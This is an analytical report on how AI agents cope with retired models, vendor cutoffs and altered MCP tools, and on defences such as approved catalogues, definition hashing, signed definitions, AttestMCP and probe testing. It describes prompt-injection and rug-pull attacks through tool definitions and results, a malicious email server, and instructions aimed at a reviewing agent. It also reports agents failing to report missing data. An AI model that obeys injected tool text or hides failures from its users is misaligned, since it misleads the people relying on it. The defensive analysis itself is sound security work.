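A move after the shutdown date doesn't always mean that something had stopped working. Kim's abstract describes the 82% as coming after the application had started to fail, but the sample that the two readers checked doesn't support this. They classed 40% of the real late moves as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Applying the 40% to the estimate for all moves gives:

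0.82 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33

By this rough calculation, about a third of all moves were repairs after a shutdown. The true share may be higher, because developers can fix a fault without describing it. In other cases, nobody was using the application, or the developer had stopped using the old model months before and only later deleted its name.

The sample is also limited to public projects whose developers named the retired model when they recorded the change. Projects that broke and were never repaired are mostly missing, which makes the picture look better than it is. On the other hand, the search may have favoured late repairs, because one of its terms was "model_not_found", an error that developers would normally see only after a shutdown. GitHub also limits how many results a search returns, and Kim kept only the first 200 to 300 for each period. I would expect a company with paying customers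 to watch shutdown dates more closely than a hobby project does, but I can't check that from this study.

### Quiet failures and larger repairs for agents

A request to a retired model usually returns an error, but the application's code can hide it. In 14 of 180 real moves (8%), the readers found that the software had caught the error and carried on. Some applications showed an apology in the chat, an empty result or demonstration data. An application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In another project, an analysis feature failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

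An agent that used the dog-breed application as a tool would have received a plausible answer and no error. The experiments on failed lookups showed that models are much less likely to report a failure in that situation.

Repairs were also larger in applications that contained agents or tool calls. Half of them needed at least 63 added lines, compared with 6 for applications that only send prompts to a model:

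| Type of application | Moves | Median files changed | Median lines added | Late (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agents or tool calls | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a model the developer has fine-tuned | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The gap between agents and simpler applications may be smaller than it looks. Kim inferred the type of application from the changed code, and a longer change is more likely to contain a tool call. If a developer replaced only the model's name in an agent, the study could have counted it as a prompt-only application.

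Changing the model name isn't always enough, because a newer model may reject settings that the old one accepted. The name was usually written into the program's code, since only 6% of moves changed only settings or documentation. Kim argues that keeping the name in a setting would have reduced most of these repairs to one line. Few developers seem to have tested the replacement thoroughly, since only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests.

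### How much does longer notice help?

Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, a statistical model that relates the odds of a late move to the length of the notice. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice in days was −1.36. This means that multiplying the notice by some factor multiplies the odds of a late move by that factor to the power −1.36. For a doubling:

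2^−1.36 ≈ 0.39

Anthropic gave 60 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku, and 86% of moves were late, so the odds of a late move were 0.86 / 0.14 ≈ 6.1. With 120 days' notice, the predicted odds are 61% lower, at 6.1 × 0.39 ≈ 2.4, but the predicted share of late moves falls by less, to 2.4 / 3.4 ≈ 71%. With a full year's notice, the predicted share is about 35%.

OpenAI did give a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building assistants that can call tools. It closed on 26 August 2026, and only 14% of the moves that Kim found were late. The other retirements fit the calculation less well:

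| Notice | Retired services | Late moves (raw) | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 76 days | Five groups of Claude models | 79% to 97% | 87% |
| 114 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 98% |
| 179 to 234 days | Five groups of OpenAI models | 59% to 97% | 77% |
| 365 days | Assistants API | 14% | 14% |

The notices in the third row are about three times as long as those in the first. The coefficient predicts that tripling the notice would reduce late moves from 87% to about 61%, but the average was 77%. Much of the estimated effect therefore seems to come from the Assistants API.

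That service was unusual because, as Kim points out, leaving it meant rewriting code, not just changing a model's name. A bigger job may encourage developers to plan ahead. Anthropic gave all the short notices and OpenAI gave all the long ones, so differences between the two companies' customers could also explain part of the pattern.

The 14% is probably too low as well. Kim's data end in September 2026, about a month after the Assistants API closed, and across the whole study only 27% of late moves came within a month. Kim had found 217 moves away from the service, about 30 of them late. If the rest follow at the usual pace, the 30 will grow to about 111, and the late share will be:

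111 / (187 + 111) ≈ 0.37, or 37%

This is a rough projection, but even 37% would be far better than the 86% for Claude 3 Haiku. Long notice very likely helps, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the regression suggests.

A shutdown date that moves may have less effect than a firm one. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Developers switched away from it at a nearly constant rate of 23 to 29 moves a week from February to July, with no rush before or after the deadline. But Kim counted 25 times as many fixes in the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns as in a normal week. Kim can't tell whether Google's shutdown was gradual or fewer of the projects depended on the model.

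Notice also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Providers email the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor who has left. Several developers learned that a service had been retired only when they got an error. Kim suggests putting a warning in the service's ordinary responses, where the running software could detect it. Providers would probably lose few customers by giving longer notice, since only 8% of the moves went to a different provider.

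### Does an abstraction layer help?

An abstraction layer is software between an application and its model providers that lets a developer change models in one place. Kim found that 70% of moves away from retiring models were late in projects that already had a layer, almost the same as the 72% in projects without one. The layer doesn't track shutdown dates, so somebody still has to notice the announcement and choose a replacement.

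Kim also concludes that an existing layer made repairs smaller, but the published medians don't clearly show this. The median repair added 20 lines in projects with a layer and 8 in projects without one. Twenty lines is small only compared with the 164 that developers added when they built a layer during the move. Projects with layers may be more complicated to begin with, so a layer could still save work in a given project. The comparison covers only 115 moves, and Kim's software missed more than half of the layers the human readers identified.

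### When a vendor ends a product

OpenAI closed its ChatGPT plugins in 2024, about a year after introducing them. The vendors' own services could continue, but users could no longer reach them through a plugin, so one platform's decision removed many vendors' tools at once.

In May 2026, the games company Unity was promoting an MCP server that let agents such as Claude Code inspect and edit a project in the Unity Editor, its program for building games (Unity, 2026). Within months, Unity deprecated that server in favour of one that comes with its command-line tool. Both servers use MCP, but users have to install the new software and change their client's settings. Controlling a running editor through the new server also requires Unity 6.0 LTS or later.

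Unity says the new tool's direct commands are faster than MCP and use fewer tokens, and it keeps the new MCP server for agents that can't run such commands. The tool is free and doesn't require a subscription to Unity AI. Some users still wanted the old server, and an August thread on Unity's forum was titled "How to get MCP server back?" The old server is part of a package that runs on the user's own machine, so people who keep the package may be able to use it for a while longer, which isn't possible with a hosted service that has shut down.

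Tools can also disappear because their developers fear that a vendor has banned them. Unity changed its terms of service on 30 June 2026, and developers worried that the new wording prohibited unofficial MCP servers. According to Roboin's *Unity Terms update raises concerns over a ban on third-party AI* (2026), Unity's support account replied on Reddit that the restrictions didn't apply to integrations that work only with the local editor and project files. Some developers had nevertheless taken down their projects by 2 July, when Unity had not yet issued an official statement.

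### When a vendor cuts off a competitor

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would stop supplying models to the code editor Cursor, but reversed the decision before anyone lost access to existing models. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and said it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime.

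OpenAI said it made the decision because it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) accuses Musk's companies of breaking earlier agreements, including a contract with Twitter. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI described the 76 days' notice as the longest the contract provided.

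Shah and Kalia, in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, reported the responses to OpenAI's decision. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Anthropic, which competes with both companies, said it would provide more computing power for Claude models in Cursor.

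Developers could have worked around the cutoff by switching to another company's model within Cursor, or by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to the editor and paying the standard prices. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that using their own accounts wouldn't reproduce every feature. The law offered less help, at least in the European Union, where cloud switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

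When the 12 November deadline came, OpenAI extended it without announcing a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, adds the newer Astra models, and strengthens protections around how SpaceX can use the models and their output. OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams.

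Developers who had moved their work away from OpenAI's models by November turned out not to have needed to. Reversals like this one, and postponements like Google's, give people a reason to wait, which may partly explain why so many of the moves in Kim's study were late. Waiting is still risky. In June 2025, Anthropic blocked the coding tool Windsurf from accessing Claude models after news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, and the purchase then fell through.

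### When the login systems don't match

In the earlier Azure DevOps example, Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor couldn't log in to Microsoft's remote server. Microsoft's launch announcement of 5 August, *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026), explains that they need one of two features missing from Entra, Microsoft's login system. With dynamic client registration, a client registers itself with the login system automatically. With a client ID metadata document, the login system reads a description that the client's maker has published on the web.

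The protocol was changing at the same time. InfoQ reports that MCP's July revision gives first preference to clients already registered with the login system, then to metadata documents. Dynamic registration remains only as a deprecated fallback, due for removal after summer 2027. If Microsoft added only dynamic registration, the fix would therefore be temporary.

A reader asked whether Microsoft had intentionally restricted the server to its own clients. Dan Hellem, the product manager, said it had not and that the team was still working through difficulties with registering outside clients in advance. InfoQ also interprets the problem as a technical dependency rather than a strategy, partly because Microsoft promised to keep a local version with the same features.

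Microsoft's own products did get access sooner, though. When Microsoft (2026) released a preview in March, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, Claude and ChatGPT were among the clients that had to wait. By August the Copilot tool could connect, but Claude and ChatGPT still couldn't. Microsoft owns GitHub, and a login may simply be easier to arrange within one company, so this doesn't show that Microsoft meant to keep competitors out.

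Teams that use Claude or Cursor can run the local server, but they have to install it, maintain it and manage its login details themselves. Microsoft had given no date for the missing features when InfoQ reported on the release. Organisations that use ordinary Microsoft accounts instead of Entra can't use the remote server, and Microsoft announced no plan to change that.

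## Which controls catch harmful or altered tools?

Reviewing a server's code before listing it can catch harmful code, and comparing tool definitions can catch altered text. Neither shows what a remote server does with the data it receives, so an operator also has to limit what each tool can reach and which calls can run without a person's approval. The evidence for most of these controls is thin because companies describe their own systems without publishing detection rates, and most measured results come from researchers testing their own designs.

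### Before listing: approved catalogues

An approved catalogue limits an agent's search to servers that somebody has reviewed. A review loses its value if the code can change afterwards, so Docker ties each local server in its catalogue to one Git commit, because altered code can't keep the same commit hash. Labels and version tags don't give this protection, since "latest" points to whatever code is newest and a developer can delete a version tag and recreate it for different code (Docker, 2025).

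Every night, Docker's software checks each server's original project for newer code and proposes any new commit as a separate change to the catalogue. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, examine the changes and rate the risk. A critical finding blocks the update, while high and medium findings produce only a warning. In December 2025, Docker's staff still read the reports, but the company planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the ratings.

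The code under review may contain instructions aimed at the reviewing agent, so Docker runs the agent in a container with read-only access to the code, no secret keys and no direct internet connection. The instructions could still lead the agent to write a favourable report, but they couldn't make it steal keys or alter the code.

This kind of review would have had a good chance of catching "postmark-mcp", whose harmful version added a single line that copied every email to its developer. Docker uses that case to argue for its approach but gives no detection rate. By December 2025, its reviewers had found logic errors that affected security but no malicious code, which could mean either that there was none or that they had missed it.

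Commit pinning covers only the local servers that Docker builds. The packages a server depends on can still change unless the project locks them too, as Corelight did when it froze its servers.

Companies also need to enforce the catalogue. *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns against keeping the approved list as a document that agents can bypass. AWS recommends sending every call through a gateway and adding a policy that refuses any tool it doesn't expressly permit. Without the policy, any agent that reaches the gateway can use every tool on it. On developers' machines, the client fetches the approved list at startup and typically every 24 hours, and shuts down any local server that is no longer listed. A harmful server could keep running for up to a day after the company removes it from the list.

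Kraishan found that records in the official MCP registry contain no tool definitions to review, so the registry can't serve as this kind of catalogue.

Reviewers also need to know that the agent loads what they approved. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, a system that checks this for agent skills. A committee of auditors reviews each skill, and a tamper-evident registry stores the approved text or its hash. Before the skill reaches the model, a loader compares it with the registry's record.

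In tests with 1,079 published skills, SIGIL was 95.1% accurate on rug pulls and caught every change made on the user's machine, as expected, because any change to a file changes its hash. The loader's check took less than half a millisecond, and consulting the registry took 52 to 158 milliseconds. The method works because a skill is a file that the loader can hash, but the loader can't hash a remote server's code.

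### At connection: hashing a definition and asking again

A host can detect altered definitions by storing a hash of each one that the user approves.

For the railway's "book_train" tool, the check would work like this:

1. When the user approves the tool, the host arranges its name, description and input format in a standard order, so that reordering the fields doesn't count as a change.
2. The host computes the hash, which might begin "7c1e", and stores it.
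3. Each time the host fetches the tool list, it computes the hash again.
4. If the hash matches, the host passes the definition to the model. If it now begins "b04a", the host holds the definition back, shows the user the old and new text, and asks for consent again.

This would have caught the "productivity-suite" server, which replaced its definitions after three tool calls, but only if the host compared the definitions at every fetch. MCP has no built-in way for clients to detect such changes and doesn't require a log of tool calls, as *ChainWatch* (2026) notes. *MCP-38*, a list of threats by Shen and colleagues, includes the missing integrity check and recommends stored hashes, signatures and a permanent record of every change.

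The AI development kit from the web company Vercel includes a function that hashes each tool's description, input format and title, according to code displayed by Socket. Developers who use the function still have to store the approved hashes and decide what happens when one changes. They also need a separate check for text outside those three fields, such as a server's general instructions to the model.

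Hashing can't detect a tool that was already harmful when the user first approved it, because an unchanged definition always matches its stored hash. A changed hash also doesn't show whether the new text is harmful, so a corrected spelling mistake triggers the same consent request as an attack. Nobody has measured how often tool definitions change across a random sample of servers, so it is hard to estimate how many requests a user would face. For automated screening, at least, rechecking only changed text saves a lot of work, as Bharti found with registry descriptions.

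A developer can avoid these requests by keeping a fixed copy of the definitions. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* describes a program that writes these definitions into the developer's project, where colleagues can review any change. The tools still call the original server, so calls can fail if the supplier renames a field.

### Signed and versioned definitions

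A hash shows that a text has changed, but it doesn't identify the author. A digital signature can identify the author, who signs the text with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures and version numbers to MCP tool definitions. For the railway's tool, the process has six steps:

1. The railway creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and distributes the public key, for example through the host application or a trusted directory.
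2. It writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. It can add a hash of its API contract, the document that specifies which requests its booking system accepts.
3. It signs the whole definition. Any later change requires a new version number and a new signature.
4. The client checks the signature against the railway's public key and rejects the definition if the check fails.
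5. The client looks up the version that the user last approved. It asks for approval if the tool is new or the version number is higher. If the number is the same but the content has changed, it records possible tampering and asks again.
6. After approval, the client stores the version number, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

ETDI would stop an attacker from presenting a copied definition as the railway's, provided the client knows which key belongs to the railway. A user could still approve the look-alike "northrail-ticket", signed with the attacker's own valid key.

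Two of the client's rules seem too lenient. If a tool's content changes but its version number doesn't, the client asks the user whether to accept it, though the user has little basis for judging. The client could refuse the changed content instead, since ETDI requires a new version number for every change. ETDI also lets each client decide whether to accept a version older than the approved one. An attacker could exploit a permissive client by resending an old definition that has a known flaw and a valid signature.

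Bhatt and colleagues published working code but no tests against attacks, so the case for ETDI rests on its design.

### Certified servers and signed messages

Maloyan and Namiot's attacks succeeded in 52.8% of cases through ordinary MCP. They also tested their proposed defence, an MCP extension called AttestMCP. It requires each server to obtain a certificate from an outside authority, such as a host's maker. The certificate lists the kinds of MCP feature the server may use. Each message includes a code that proves which server sent it, plus a timestamp and a one-time number to stop attackers from resending it. The host also labels requests with the server they came from and asks the user before passing data from one server to another.

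| Attack | Success with MCP alone | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a document | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Instructions in a tool's result | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing the use of another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| A server asking the host's model to process a text | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All scenarios | 52.8% | 12.4% |

AttestMCP added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the certificate. That delay is small compared with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds a model typically takes to respond.

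The loss of function matters more. Maloyan and Namiot also measured how restricting the flow of data between servers affected ordinary tasks:

| Data may pass between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| After the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never | 8.7% | 61.8% |

These results make the main reported attack rate of 8.7% look too favourable. According to the paper, AttestMCP asks the user about such transfers by default, but the 8.7% matches the setting that forbids them all. If the main test used that setting, 61.8% of tasks were completed, not 87.4%.

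The tests also assume that users read each request carefully, which Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge may not happen. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence, and the three models they used are now old. They credit the largest improvements to isolation and labelling, not to the certificates, and a certified server can still send harmful content.

### Why a valid signature doesn't vouch for a remote server

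A signature on a tool definition covers the definition's text but not the code, which runs on the supplier's machine. The railway could sign "book_train" in January and change its server in June to sell travellers' names to advertisers. The definition, hash and signature would all stay the same.

In Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool's supplier changes the code so that it uploads financial documents, but leaves the version at 1.0. The supplier doesn't need to alter the signed definition to do this, so the client would find nothing wrong. The hash of the API contract would help only if the contract changed, and the supplier computes the hash.

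A company can test behaviour directly. Chen and colleagues, who found changed responses from 7 of 59 version-pinned tools, built ProbeID for this purpose. When a company approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to several hundred test inputs and stores the responses. Later it repeats a random selection and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much. If a change affects a share φ of inputs, the chance that m random tests include at least one affected input is 1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ. For a change that affects 5% of inputs, 32 tests give:

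1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81, or 81%

Harmless variation makes detection harder because the software has to tolerate some differences. With the study's original tolerance, changes to one input in twenty went undetected in 14 of 22 local tools.

Chen and colleagues also ran an agent on 16 tasks with altered tools. Without ProbeID, the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks. With ProbeID, it still received wrong values in 9, because the test inputs for two of the tools never triggered the change. The benchmark counted every task as completed, whether or not the agent received wrong values, so a company that monitored only completion would have missed the errors.

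ProbeID can't detect a server that returns the right answer but also sends the data elsewhere, as "postmark-mcp" did. It also works only on tools that a company can safely run hundreds of times, so a tool that buys train tickets can be checked only in a test system.

### At each change: Microsoft's run-time screening

Microsoft compares and screens tool definitions automatically for 365 Copilot agents that use dynamic discovery. In each session, its platform takes four steps:

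1. It fetches the current definitions from the MCP server.
2. It compares them with the last known set.
3. It screens every new or altered tool with two kinds of classifier, programs that sort text into categories. One kind applies Microsoft's rules for responsible AI, and the other looks for instructions hidden in outside text.
4. It activates the tools that pass and blocks the changes that fail.

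A renamed field should pass, but if the railway's new description orders the model to read private files, the screening should block the change.

An agent's details page shows administrators that its tools may change, but the main list of agents doesn't. Administrators can block the agent, release it to a small group first, and find its interactions in the audit log. However, they can't turn off dynamic discovery on its own, either for one agent or for the whole organisation. Microsoft presents this as one less policy for them to learn. A company that trusts an agent's current tools but wants to review new ones itself must accept whatever passes the screening or give up the agent.

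Microsoft says its processes "guarantee" that the assurances given at publication continue to hold, but its documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates. "Guarantee" is also too strong because the classifiers screen definitions and not the server's code. Subtle wording may get past them, as Wang and colleagues' revised advertisements usually got past language models acting as reviewers, though Microsoft's classifiers may do better. The feature is reaching Microsoft's own agents first, where the publisher is presumably less of a worry than it will be with outside agents.

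OpenAI does something similar for plugins, its current name for packages of MCP connections and skills in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* says the company scans each published plugin's server daily. If a changed definition fails the checks, the approved one stays in use, and a new tool remains unavailable until OpenAI approves it. The railway could keep selling tickets while OpenAI held back its new description, as long as the railway's server still accepted calls in the old format.

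### At each call: least privilege, isolation and network limits

Least privilege means giving a tool only the access its task requires. An agent that books trains might be allowed to spend up to £100 per ticket and write to one calendar, but not to open other files. This limits the damage even if every earlier check has failed.

Several research systems enforce such limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes Progent, which generates rules about tools and their inputs, and AgentBound, which gives each MCP server a list of permissions. ETDI includes an optional policy check based on the tool, the action, the data and circumstances such as the time of day. The check can also forbid one tool from calling another, which could block some of the harmful tool combinations that Zha and colleagues found.

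Whoever writes the rules has to anticipate the attack. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the rules set no limit on the total, and never when they did. A rule that only limits the price of each ticket to £100 would likewise allow an agent to buy fifty tickets.

Isolation restricts what a local server can access. A container can hide the user's files from the server, and network rules can restrict it to the addresses it needs. The wallpaper tool couldn't upload documents hidden from it this way. But these limits probably wouldn't have stopped "postmark-mcp", because the stolen copies could leave through the email service that the tool was permitted to use. A check on the model's call would also have missed the blind-copy address, because the server added it afterwards.

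The operator can restrict what the agent sends to a remote server but not what the supplier does with it. AWS therefore recommends a stricter security review for remote servers, along with network controls that allow connections only to the addresses they require.

### How often does a person approve the call?

Only 37% of the MCP applications that Majeed and colleagues examined waited for approval before running a tool. In 77.2% of the applications, users could switch servers or tools on and off in advance. The most common combination, found in 40.0% of applications, was a log and an on-off switch with no approval step. Another 20.0% had neither a switch nor an approval step, so the model could call any tool.

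These figures are counts of programs, and a language model classified most of the code. They show which applications have an approval step but not how often users leave it on or read the requests.

Users probably don't read every approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent take any action without asking, often because it would otherwise have made hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effects. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, allows whatever code that file contains to run.

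*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, not growing trust. A company could therefore be wrong to treat a long record of approvals as evidence that a tool is safe. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the usual alternative to user approval in commercial agents is a language model that reviews actions for the user, who may have little or no control over it.

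Agents may be able to make fewer and better approval requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, agents completed all 97 harmless test tasks with an average of 0.75 requests per task. The approvers were simulated, so the result shows that agents can work with few interruptions but doesn't show whether real people would judge the requests well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that only one approach, adjusting the checks to the risk of each action, was claimed to provide both high security and little fatigue. No commercial product had adopted it.

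Even a careful user can judge only what the approval request shows. Someone approving a £40 ticket to Leeds can check the price and date, but not whether the server also keeps a copy of the card number.

### Which attacks do the controls cover?

The controls have different gaps when applied to cases from earlier sections. The entries below are inferences from how each control works, not test results.

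| Case | Review of each code update | Comparing definitions | Limits and approval at each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| "productivity-suite" changes its text after three calls | Likely to catch it, since the published code contained the trigger | Catches it at the next fetch | May stop the agent from reading login keys |
| "postmark-mcp" copies every email | Likely to catch the added line | Misses it | Probably miss it |
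| A package beneath a pinned server turns harmful | Misses it unless the review includes packages | Misses it | Can limit the damage on the user's machine |
| A stranger takes over a remote server's expired address | Misses it | Catches it only if the definitions change | Can limit what the agent sends |

In the last case, a signature check would help catch altered definitions, because controlling the address doesn't give the new owner the old owner's private key. The check would still pass if the new owner sent the old signed definitions unchanged.

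Rostamzadeh and colleagues made a broader comparison in April 2026, matching 13 defences to 49 attacks across the six layers of their taxonomy. The percentages below are the highest share of a layer's attacks that any one defence covers:

| Layer | Highest coverage | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 44% | MCIP-Guardian and MCP-Guard |
| Host application | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| Client software | 36% | MCP-Guardian, MCP-Defender and AIM-MCP |
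| Server | 50% | MCP-Guardian and ToolHive |
| Network connection | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | ToolHive |

"Coverage" here means that a defence is positioned to detect, block or limit an attack. The researchers didn't measure whether defences succeed, so ToolHive's 100% doesn't mean that it stops every attack through a registry. The figure is also doubtful because the paper's attack-by-attack list shows ToolHive covering none of the six attacks in that layer.

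The taxonomy is more useful for deciding where a control belongs. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign control of rug pulls first to the registry and then to the host, because a registry receives only what the supplier submits, and harmful behaviour may begin once the tool is running. A company that relies on a reviewed catalogue therefore still needs checks in the host.

### A reviewed set or a flexible one?

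A fixed set of reviewed tools is safer, but it gives up some of the benefits of dynamic discovery. OpenAI has tried both approaches. Under its earlier guidelines, the names, input formats and descriptions of published tools were "locked for safety", according to a developer's post in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. Any change required a new review.

The delay affected suppliers. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reported that a small change to one description didn't appear in ChatGPT even after the user reinstalled the plugin. A reply explained that the supplier had to submit a new version for review, and that removing or renaming a tool could break the published version. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* confirms that the lock didn't freeze the tool's behaviour, since calls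 still went to the supplier's live server. OpenAI's current system lets changes to hosted tools go live after automated checks. Suppliers will probably welcome this, but a person may never read the new text.

The savings in the tool-search tests came from loading fewer tool definitions, so much of the measured benefit of discovery doesn't require unknown suppliers. A company can keep those savings by letting an agent search a large catalogue of reviewed tools, but it gives up immediate updates and the ability to add an unfamiliar server during a task.

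The right balance depends on how much harm a mistake could do. An agent that looks up train times from public data can probably use automatically screened updates, provided it has no access to private files or accounts. For an agent that buys tickets or sends email, I would accept the delay of a reviewed catalogue and require a person's approval before it adds any server from outside the catalogue. Waiting for approval will sometimes hold up an urgent task when the catalogue has no suitable tool. Users are also most likely to approve a stranger's server without looking closely in that situation.

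## How can an operator prepare for losing a vendor, and who is responsible?

An operator can prepare by listing everything an agent depends on, choosing reviewed substitutes for the most important tools, and rehearsing what the agent does when one of those tools disappears. The operator has to do this before a vendor announces a shutdown, because many vendors promise little or no notice. Most official guidance on AI agents is only advice, but EU law requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep tested exit plans for the technology behind their critical functions.

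### A plan for one agent with five tools

Suppose a small company has an agent that arranges staff travel. It looks up train times, books tickets, adds trips to the calendar, emails the traveller and files the expense claim, using an outside vendor's tool for each task.

The company starts by listing what the agent depends on. The US National Security Agency (NSA)'s *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends an inventory of all MCP agents and tools, with their versions, patch history and known security problems. The company also has to know who could withdraw each tool. For a remote server, SkillSafe's *NSA MCP Guidance*, a blog post from a company that checks agent skills, suggests recording the address, operator, login method, tools and the data the server should receive. Each tool also needs someone inside the company who is responsible for it. Nwodo's *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation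 Policy. Steal It* (2026) recommends naming a person or a rota, because a team name on an internal web page goes out of date.

The company then scores each tool from 1 to 3 for the harm of losing it and for the difficulty of replacing it, and multiplies the two. The scores here are invented:

| Tool and supplier | Harm × difficulty | Prepared substitute | What the agent does if both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
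| Ticket booking, from the railway | 3 × 3 = 9 | A ticket reseller's server | Buys nothing and asks a person to book |
| Email, from an office software company | 2 × 3 = 6 | An account with another email provider | Saves a draft and shows it to the traveller |
| Expense claims, from a start-up | 2 × 2 = 4 | The finance team's own form | Keeps the receipt and files it later |
| Calendar, from the same office software company | 1 × 3 = 3 | A calendar file that the traveller can import | Lists the times in its reply |
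| Train times, from a volunteer's local server | 2 × 1 = 2 | A saved copy of the server | Reports that it can't confirm the times, and doesn't book |

The products are only a guide to which tool to deal with first. Ranking by tool also hides that email and calendar share a supplier. If that office software company cut the customer off, the customer would lose both at once, perhaps along with the login that staff use for everything else. Scored as a single supplier, the company might rank level with the railway. The model provider supplies none of the five tools, but the agent can't do anything without a model, so the provider belongs at the top of the list.

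The company should choose substitutes while everything still works, so that it has time to give the reseller's server the same review it gave the railway's, open an account and set a spending limit. The reseller's server should stay disconnected until the company needs it, because a harmful server can do more damage when the agent is also connected to several others.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. If the reseller is already on that list and the agent can't search outside it, the agent can't turn to an unknown server during an outage. The guidance describes a similar hypothetical scenario, in which a group of agents runs short of computing resources, parts of the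 system fail, and an agent selects a malicious or badly configured tool.

### Stopping safely and rehearsing the loss

The same guidance advises operators to make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and to keep them partly working when something fails. For the travel agent, the right response depends on when the failure happens. If the booking fails, the agent shouldn't add the trip to the calendar or email the traveller, who might then turn up without a ticket. If the calendar fails after the agent has bought the ticket, the agent should keep the ticket and report the missing entry. If the railway's server stops responding halfway through a purchase, the agent should record the journey and the time, and ask a person to check for a charge before anyone tries to buy the ticket again.

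A rehearsal shows whether the agent follows these rules. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests chaos testing (causing faults on purpose) and recommends trying agents in an isolated environment first. The company could run a copy of its agent with test accounts and block the railway's address. It should then repeat this with a server that returns half a timetable and no error, since agents cope much worse with missing data than with a plain refusal. A third rehearsal could block the model provider. Each time, the company would note whether the agent stopped where it should, whether anyone received an alert, and how long the switch took.

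Substitutes need regular tests too. At the monthly loss of 4.2% found in the random sample from the official MCP registry, the chance that an unchecked substitute would be unreachable after a year is:

1 − 0.958¹² ≈ 0.40, or 40%

The true figure is probably lower, because some of the servers in that sample may have been down only briefly and the weakest ones tend to disappear first. A monthly test call would remove most of this uncertainty.

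### What a second vendor does and doesn't buy

If each of two ticket servers is down 2% of the time and their failures are independent, the share of time when both are down is:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

Over a year, the company would be unable to book tickets for about 3.5 hours instead of 7 days.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the two servers share a host. Suppose a quarter of each server's downtime comes from failures at the same hosting company. The host is then down 0.5% of the time, each server's own faults account for roughly another 1.5%, and both are down for:

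0.005 + 0.995 × 0.015² ≈ 0.0052, or 0.52%

That comes to about 46 hours a year, 13 times as long as with independent failures. Shared hosts are a real concern, since one took down 47 servers in the registry sample.

A shared model provider matters even more. If a task needs all five tools and the model, and each is down 2% of the time, at least one is down 1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11.4% of the time. Adding a second, independent vendor for every tool reduces this to about 2.2%, nearly all of it caused by the model. To reduce it much further, the company would need a second model provider and would have to test the agent on the second model beforehand. Software that lets a developer change models in one place makes the switch possible but doesn't seem to make developers switch any earlier.

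Two vendors can also depend on the same service even if they use different hosts. The reseller probably gets its tickets from the railway's own booking system. The reseller's server would help if the railway closed its MCP server, but not if the booking system failed.

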